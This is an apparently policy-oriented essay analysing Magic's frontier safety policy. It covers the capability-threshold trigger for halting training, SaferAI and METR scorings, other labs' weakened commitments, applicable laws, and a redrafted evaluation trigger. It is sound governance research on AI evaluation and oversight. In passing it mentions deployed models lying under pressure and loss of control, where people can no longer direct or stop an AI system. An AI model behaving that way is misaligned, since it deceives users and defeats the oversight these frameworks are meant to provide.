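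A number also makes the promise easier to check. Pistillo cites British government guidance that thresholds should be ones on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". A LiveCodeBench score comes much closer to this than the phrase "meaningful uplift", which several companies use. Testers could disagree about whether a model that scores 49% or 51% has crossed the threshold, but not about one that scores 80%.

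The halt for missing evaluations is explicit too. Stelling and colleagues find that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they write about pausing, so they can always decide that the danger isn't serious enough. Magic's halt depends on a score and on whether the evaluations exist, not on anyone's opinion of the danger.

### The case against it

It is much clearer when the halt starts than when it ends. Magic both writes the evaluations and decides whether they are adequate, so if it were in a hurry, it could write a thin set in a week and carry on. Stelling and colleagues object that when companies put off the details, outsiders can't assess how well prepared they are until the danger has arrived. Pistillo reports a similar complaint about Anthropic, which had not yet defined its highest capability thresholds. Pistillo doesn't discuss Magic, but the complaint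 applies more strongly to a company that put off all of its tests.

An early promise may also be easy to make because it means little. On 16 of their 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues gave the highest mark to a company outside the five they regard as leading the field. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from these companies, but also that companies behind the frontier are under less pressure to carry out their commitments and so can easily publish ambitious ones. Magic's willingness in 2024 to accept a halt is therefore weak evidence that it would accept one in 2027.

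Magic also evaluates its own models, and Stelling and colleagues score it 0% on letting third parties repeat those evaluations, on internal audit and on sharing evaluation results. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a catalogue entry for companies that buy software, lists no security or AI-management certification for Magic. This is weak evidence, because the entry doesn't distinguish a missing certificate from an undisclosed one.

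Staff could partly make up for the lack of outside checks, since they would be the first to know about a breach. But Magic also scores 0% on encouraging them to speak up. Anthropic and G42 score 90% because both promise a way to report breaches anonymously. In a company with about 50 employees, colleagues might work out who made an anonymous report, so Magic's staff would also need a firm promise that the company won't retaliate.

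Magic can also change the policy's text. Before raising the threshold, the board needs public evidence that the spread of stronger models is safe, but the board itself judges that evidence.

The policy contains no penalty for breaking it. Magic could still lose customers, staff and investors over a breach, but only if people found out. Suppose a halt would cost a company $20 million in lost time, and getting caught ignoring one would cost it $50 million. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, ignoring the halt costs $10 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would ignore it. Halting is cheaper only if the chance is above 40%, because the average cost of ignoring the halt is then more than $20 million.

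These figures are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. The public benchmark makes exposure more likely after a release, when anyone can run it on the model. It does little during the months when only Magic can test a finished model, which is when the halt would apply. During those months, the promise depends mostly on the character of Magic's leaders and on whether its engineers would object.

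### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues' study for SaferAI is the most detailed public assessment of Magic's text. They scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, and firm wording scores higher than "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

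| Dimension | Magic | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 12% | 16% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 14% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% |
| Risk governance | 10% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 11% | 18% | 34% |

Magic came tenth, ahead of Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%. The criteria are so demanding that a company copying the industry's best practice on every one would score only 54%.

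Magic did well against other companies where it had committed itself to numbers. It tied with Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon for the best mark on quantitative risk thresholds, although that mark was 25%, which in this scheme means only that a company has partially addressed the point. It also tied with G42 for the best mark, again 25%, for having outsiders vet its evaluation methods. Magic got 50% for its go/no-go protocols, the rules for deciding whether to continue developing or to release a model, while six companies got 75%.

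Some of the low score follows from Magic's decision to wait. The company could hardly specify detailed safeguards for tests it hadn't designed, which probably explains much of its 8% for risk treatment. But a median score there would have raised its overall score only to about 14%.

The gaps in Magic's governance are harder to excuse, because a company can protect staff who report a breach, give someone the job of challenging management, and decide what it will tell governments before it has a frontier model. Magic gets 0% for all of these. Even if tests should wait until they are useful, that is no reason to put off deciding who will check that they happen.

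The study is a limited guide to Magic's behavior because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and check whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Magic would presumably get the same credit for a coding threshold of 95% as for one of 50%, although it might never reach 95%.

The rankings also depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the written frameworks, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The one-point gap between Magic and Naver is therefore not meaningful, but the 23-point gap between Magic and Anthropic probably reflects a real difference, at least between the documents.

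### METR's checklist

METR looks for nine common elements in the same twelve companies' policies and finds seven in Magic's. It checks only whether a policy contains each element, so it helps to compare its findings with the closest scores in the SaferAI study.

| Element | Companies with it, out of 12 | Magic, according to METR | Nearest mark from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes | 25% |
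| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | 6% |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes | 15% |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No | 25% (both halts together) |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | 25% (both halts together) |
| Full elicitation | 7 | No | 0% |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Yes | 50% |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes | 10% |
| Updating the policy | 12 | Yes | No equivalent |

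A "yes" from METR can mean very little. METR credits all twelve companies with some form of accountability, which in Magic's case consists of a quarterly update and engineers reporting scores to the board. Magic's two results, seven elements out of nine and 11%, are compatible because Magic mentions most of what a framework should cover but says little about each part.

METR and Stelling et al. agree that Magic does not commit to elicitation, and the passages they quote contain no such commitment. Magic could therefore run LiveCodeBench with a small reasoning budget, get 45%, and truthfully report that the model was below the threshold.

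METR's other "no" is harder to defend. METR says the policy lacks a commitment to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate safeguards are in place. But METR quotes, under a different heading, a passage in which Magic requires safeguards before a dangerous model goes into wide use.

METR gives Amazon a "yes" for a similar promise, not to deploy models above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The difference may be that Amazon also says that if the safeguards turn out not to work, it will hold the model back until it has better ones. Magic doesn't address that case. But METR also gives xAI a "yes", and quotes only its limits on how often a deployed model may answer restricted questions or lie under pressure. By the standard METR applies to these two companies, Magic's policy contains eight of the nine elements.

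An earlier edition of METR's comparison treated halting development and halting deployment as one element, so the comparison did not show this gap until METR separated them.

The two assessments disagree more sharply about other companies. METR counts Google DeepMind among those with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues give it 10% for its commitment to pause. They give xAI 50%, one of the four best marks, for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a dangerous system, but METR doesn't count xAI as having conditions for halting development. If specialists who read these documents closely can't agree on whether a company has promised to stop, the company could easily argue that it hadn't.

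### When other companies' promises became expensive

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that included specific capability thresholds. It released its Grok 4 model that July, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, who rely on AI Lab Watch for this, Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

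The draft didn't bind xAI, which may have concluded that the thresholds were too low. The final version cites independent assessments that rated its models below a human professional at realistic cyberattacks. But xAI weakened other commitments at the same time. It had committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards, and the new text mentions only that it may show them unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may notify" them. xAI had already released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results.

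The case shows that a numerical threshold does not guarantee a company will keep its promise, since xAI removed the numbers within weeks of releasing a model that exceeded them. But outsiders could notice this only because the draft had contained numbers. If xAI had promised to act on "meaningful" cyber capabilities, nobody could have shown that Grok 4 had exceeded the threshold. Magic's 50% threshold might not stop the board from changing the rule, but it would likewise make the change hard to disguise.

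Google DeepMind's framework lost some of that clarity between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The new version also allows Google DeepMind to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. Google DeepMind and xAI were the only companies that revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were tracking changes, and both frameworks became less specific.

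Anthropic's revisions matter more for judging Magic, because Anthropic had explicitly promised to pause and had the highest-scoring framework in the study. Its rules required a stricter security standard, ASL-3, for models above certain danger levels. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider threat the standard had to withstand one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that needed the standard. They found no justification for the change. Anthropic still had to meet the rest of the standard, so the promise probably led to some security work, but Anthropic weakened a requirement that would have been hard to meet on time.

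In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, which removed its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. This time it explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues treat the explanation as evidence that companies can revise their policies openly, and they cite it when noting that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

If a finding of danger automatically halts all work, everyone involved has a reason not to find any. Magic's trigger is vulnerable to this because testers have so much freedom to choose settings. An engineer who knows that a score of 51% would halt work for months may decide that the lower reasoning setting is more realistic. A less drastic consequence, such as a fixed deadline for finishing the evaluations, might produce a less biased measurement.

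Magic's commitment to halt also applies whether or not its rivals keep going. Anthropic decided that it could not keep a commitment of this kind, even though it is larger, has more safety staff and had written a far more detailed policy. Magic is unlikely to find such a commitment easier to keep.

Revisions can also strengthen a policy. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, in the Meta framework they assessed. Meta's later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, includes it beside cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. But adding a danger to a list is easier than stopping work, and the weakened commitments described here were mostly to do things that would have been expensive or embarrassing.

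These cases are also a biased sample. A company that quietly delays a model to finish its safety tests doesn't make news, and its framework doesn't change. The cases therefore show that companies sometimes rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient, but not how often they keep one.

### Whether the law applies to Magic

A law could supply the penalty that Magic's policy lacks. California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest, because it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine for breaking that framework can reach $1 million per violation, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation.

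Magic is almost certainly outside this rule, which applies only to developers with a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every training run Magic has described is far smaller. The company has raised about $500 million in total, but investment isn't revenue, and a company with no product on public sale is very unlikely to earn that much in a year.

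New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Magic would have to earn that much before either state could punish it for breaking its policy. Even then, the fine would be modest. In the earlier example, where a halt costs $20 million, a $1 million fine with a 20% chance of detection adds $200,000 to the expected cost of ignoring the policy. Such laws probably do more by forcing companies to publish their safety assessments, which makes outsiders more likely to notice a breach.

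The European Union's threshold is lower. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, and they can show compliance by signing the code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The Act has no revenue test for this. V3 used about 39% of that number of operations and V5 about 16%, so both fall below the threshold, but a run 2.6 times the size of V3 would exceed it. The duties would then apply if Magic offered the model in the EU.

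Magic may never need a run that large, because it has been building better models with less computing. According to Magic's own efficiency figures, a developer using DeepSeek V4 Pro's methods would need about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match V5's pre-training, which is above both the European and the Californian thresholds. A company that succeeds at Magic's strategy could therefore reach the frontier while staying below both thresholds. The European Commission can designate a model below the European threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to find out how capable the model was.

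## Writing a stronger trigger for a company behind the frontier

Magic may stay outside these laws for years, so any stronger duty to test its models would have to come from its own policy. METR's template for companies in this position also lets them put off the expensive tests, but the length of the delay doesn't depend on a coding score alone.

### METR's template

METR divides a company's duties into two stages. The Pre-Frontier Measures start as soon as the company adopts the policy, and consist mainly of cheap tests during development and before each release. The Frontier Measures add thorough evaluations, stronger security and safeguards. A company can stay in the first stage only while its models meet three conditions:

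- They score below every limit on a set of general benchmarks, covering question answering, mathematics and programming.
- They score below every limit on a set of low-cost hazard benchmarks, covering weapons, cyberoffense and AI R&D.
- The company has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of the three, the Frontier Measures take effect.

METR leaves the limits blank but lists published scores as a guide. It wants limits below the best models of early 2024 and, for the hazard tests, well below human experts too. On BioLP-Bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20%, so a company might choose 15%. LiveCodeBench is one of eight example tests, and METR suggests machine-learning engineering benchmarks as alternatives to it.

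A model that scored 30% on LiveCodeBench and 35% on BioLP-Bench would trigger nothing under Magic's policy, but under the template its biology score alone would require the full measures. The condition on training data covers models that might be dangerous in ways written tests miss, such as one trained on biological sequences. METR adds that specialized biological design tools may need tests beyond those in the template.

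More limits also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of exceeding the limit on each of the eight tests by luck, and the errors were independent, it would exceed at least one limit about 34% of the time. METR accepts this risk and sets its limits conservatively, because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for danger.

The company must also forecast how much training compute its models would need to pass the limits. It does this with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to smaller models that predict how larger ones will perform. A named person or team runs the tests and shares the forecasts with the chief executive and staff. Every three to six months, the company gives its scores and forecasts to an outside auditor, and it publishes the scores whenever it releases a model. If a model reaches a limit, the company must tell the auditor as well as the chief executive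 and staff, so that someone outside the company knows. The auditor can't stop a training run at this stage.

Forecasting would add little work at Magic, which already trains three models of different sizes to judge each change to its methods. But Magic would have to forecast what its models can do, not just how well they predict text, because abilities can jump while text prediction improves smoothly. In Magic's September post, a version of V5 trained with a tenth of the compute solved 31% of the private mathematics problems after a short period of reinforcement learning, and the full version solved 72%. The two differed by only 9% on the post's measure of how well a model predicts mathematical reasoning.

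Under the Frontier Measures, the company fully evaluates the first model to pass a limit, then any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. It repeats the evaluations at least every six months. It must halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluations that its security matches the model's capabilities. Before its staff can use a model that can automate AI research, the company also needs a documented argument that the model is safe.

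The template's suggested limits are now old. GPT-4o's reference score in mathematics is 76.6% on MATH, a set of contest problems generally easier than the AIME, and V5 has passed 90% on the AIME. With limits from early 2024, Magic would almost certainly have to run full evaluations already, whatever V5 scored on LiveCodeBench. METR offers early 2024 only as an example, so a company could choose a later date, but it should have to explain why the stronger models of that later date are safe enough to serve as a reference.

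### Three other ways to decide when to test

G42 developed its framework with SaferAI and METR and published it on 6 February 2025 (The National, 2025). The framework presumes that a model is safe if it scores below an outside model already shown to be safe, so a small company can reuse evaluations it could not afford to run itself. This limit rises only when testers show that a stronger model is safe, whereas Magic's "current frontier" rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

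The presumption is only as reliable as the evaluation of the outside model and the benchmarks used for the comparison. A model with uneven skills could score below the reference and still be better at hacking. Suitable references may also be hard to find among the newest models, since developers now treat some of them as having dangerous capabilities. G42 promises an in-depth evaluation when the preliminary tests can't rule out a danger, so the presumption saves money only on models that are clearly behind.

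Microsoft screens models with general benchmarks for skills such as reasoning, handling long inputs and software engineering, and looks for specific dangers only if a model shows "frontier capabilities". It repeats this screening at least every six months, so it can catch improvements from better tools or further training. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds a screening after post-training, the stage in which V5 improved so much at mathematics.

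The weakness is Microsoft's choice of which models to screen. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered any model its teams were optimizing for frontier capabilities and any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 2026 version follows the scope of laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. If Magic copied the new rule, it would probably not cover V5, because V5 used so little compute. The old rule would have covered V5 because Magic is trying to build a frontier model.

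Microsoft also screens models it has fine-tuned, or trained further, using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This would catch some products built on another developer's weights, but the threshold is high. A third of Kimi K2's training compute would be about 60% of the compute in V5's largest pre-training run, and V5 needed only a tiny fraction of that to become strong at mathematics.

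The 2025 version also defined frontier capabilities as performance beyond the existing frontier. A model that only matched the leading models might not have qualified for closer review, even if those models were dangerous. The 2026 version drops this definition without replacing it, which leaves more to Microsoft's judgment.

Naver (2024) set a goal of evaluating frontier systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. The three-month schedule catches slow improvement, and the sixfold rule is meant to catch a jump between tests. But Naver didn't define a sixfold increase in performance, and suggested training compute as an indicator. Magic's figures show that raw compute can be a very poor indicator of performance.

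| New model | Raw compute, relative to the previous model | Effective compute, relative to the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| V4 | 0.5 times | 5.5 times |
| V5 | 0.85 times | 20 times |

None of these models would have triggered an early test based on raw compute. By effective compute, all three would have crossed METR's fourfold threshold, and V3 and V5 would also have crossed Naver's sixfold one. A time-based trigger alone wouldn't have been enough, because Magic finished V5 about two months after V4. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise concludes that capability thresholds are more directly linked to risk than compute thresholds.

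Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) drops both the quarterly test and the sixfold rule. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) describes a change from a single standard based on performance to one based on context, use and impact. That makes sense for a company that puts several models into search and shopping services, but it would suit Magic poorly because V5 has no public users and its main dangers are theft and use inside the company.

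### A redrafted trigger

The redraft below combines the useful parts of these designs and uses illustrative numbers. It keeps LiveCodeBench so that the changes to Magic's wording are easy to see.

1. At the end of each stage of training, Magic will test the model on a fixed, dated list of 400 recent LiveCodeBench problems. It will make ten attempts at each and report pass@1 at whichever reasoning setting scores highest.
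2. If a model scores 25%, including in a trial run at a tenth of full scale, Magic will start writing dangerous-capability evaluations for all four threats.
3. If a model scores 45%, Magic will run those evaluations, and will halt further training until they are ready.
4. Starting with its first model, Magic will run low-cost tests for biology, cyberoffense and AI R&D. Reaching a limit that Magic has published in advance, such as 25% on BioLP-Bench, has the same effect as scoring 45% on LiveCodeBench.
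5. Magic may skip the full evaluation for one threat if the model scores at least ten points lower on relevant tests than an outside model that independent testers have found to be clearly below the red line.
6. Magic will repeat the tests every six months, or sooner if effective compute has grown fourfold.
7. A named employee will send all scores to an outside auditor within 14 days of the end of a run. Magic will publish them within 90 days, whether or not it releases the model.
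8. If the best public model scores above 70% on a benchmark, Magic will replace that benchmark within 90 days, and will set the new limit at the same level of ability as the old one.

The 70% figure comes from Microsoft, which uses a benchmark for screening only if the best models typically score below 70%. LiveCodeBench met this condition in the summer of 2024 but is now much too easy, so a company adopting this trigger today would have to apply the last clause immediately.

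### What each addition costs

The fixed coding test is cheap to run. Ten attempts at 400 problems produce 4,000 answers, or 80 million tokens if each answer takes 20,000. At the running cost RAND gave for a model like GPT-4, that is less than $400 for each reasoning setting. The main drawback is that a fixed list of problems becomes outdated, and engineers can train a model toward it. Outsiders need to know the test settings to interpret a score. If the policy were only an internal plan, Magic could leave them out, because its engineers could choose sensible settings each time.

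Setting the trigger at 45% instead of 50% allows for the sampling error in a test of 400 problems. It makes an unluckily low score less likely to delay the evaluations, but it also causes more false alarms. A model with a true solve rate of 42% has about an 11% chance of triggering the evaluations. The change is still worth making because it requires changing only one number, even if a precise margin matters little when nothing special happens at 50%.

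The warning score costs more because people have to write the evaluations earlier. Two employees working for three months would cost $275,000 at the top of the pay range Magic advertises for pre-training engineers. The warning could still save money by shortening a halt. In the earlier example of a run that scored 56%, ten weeks' warning from a trial run could have cut the halt for missing evaluations from 15 weeks to five.

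The warning score is as low as 25% because V5 jumped from 31% to 72% in mathematics. The smaller model would not have triggered a warning at 40%, although one result in mathematics is weak evidence for setting a coding score. Magic may no longer need a warning, because its next large model will very likely pass 45%. The company could skip this clause and write the evaluations now.

Low-cost hazard tests need little computing, but getting the best out of a model takes skilled work. For tests of AI agents, METR expects a company to try several sets of tools, train the model to use them, and check the transcripts for simple failures. With a weak model, that effort is usually wasted, which is the best argument for Magic's original approach. The tests are still worth running because they can catch a model with an unusual mix of skills. They would not cover autonomous replication, for which METR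 suggests no low-cost test.

The fifth clause keeps the total cost down by letting Magic skip a $1.2 million cyberoffense trial for a model that is clearly weaker at hacking than one outsiders have already cleared. A stricter company might leave this clause out, because it depends on other people's tests and a model ten points behind could still have an unusual skill. But a company of Magic's size might find a policy without this exemption too expensive to keep.

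Retesting every six months would take engineers a few days. A company that replaces its models every few months could drop the calendar rule, since it tests each new model anyway. The rule becomes more useful once customers depend on an agent that keeps learning after release.

Magic would probably object most to publishing scores. METR's template requires scores only when a company releases a model, and Magic has released none of V2 to V5, so under that wording it could have kept all their scores private. Counting the deadline from the end of the training run closes this gap, but it also lets competitors learn how often and how well Magic trains. Magic has already published V5's mathematics results beside its competitors', so one more score should do little commercial harm after 90 days. The case for withholding exact hazard scores is stronger, because thieves could use a high score to identify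 weights worth stealing. Magic could give the exact hazard scores to the auditor and publish only whether the model had reached the limit. If each review cost $25,000, two a year would cost about 1% as much as V5's largest run.

Replacing a saturated benchmark takes the most judgment. Magic would have to run several public models on both the old test and the new one. If two models that score 44% and 46% on the old test score 18% and 22% on the new one, the new trigger would be about 20%. One candidate is LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of 584 harder contest problems. PPC Land reported that in June 2025 the best models solved 53% of its medium problems and none of its hard ones without outside tools. Those results are too old to show whether the benchmark still meets the 70% rule, so Magic would have to test current models on it first.

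A small company could reasonably keep the old benchmark for longer, because a test on which the best models score 90% can still show whether a weaker one has passed 45%. But as the problems get older, more of them end up in training data. Replacing the benchmark for that reason would not justify letting more capable models go untested. If Magic wanted to raise the level of ability that triggers the evaluations, the board should decide that separately and publish its evidence that models at the higher level are safe.
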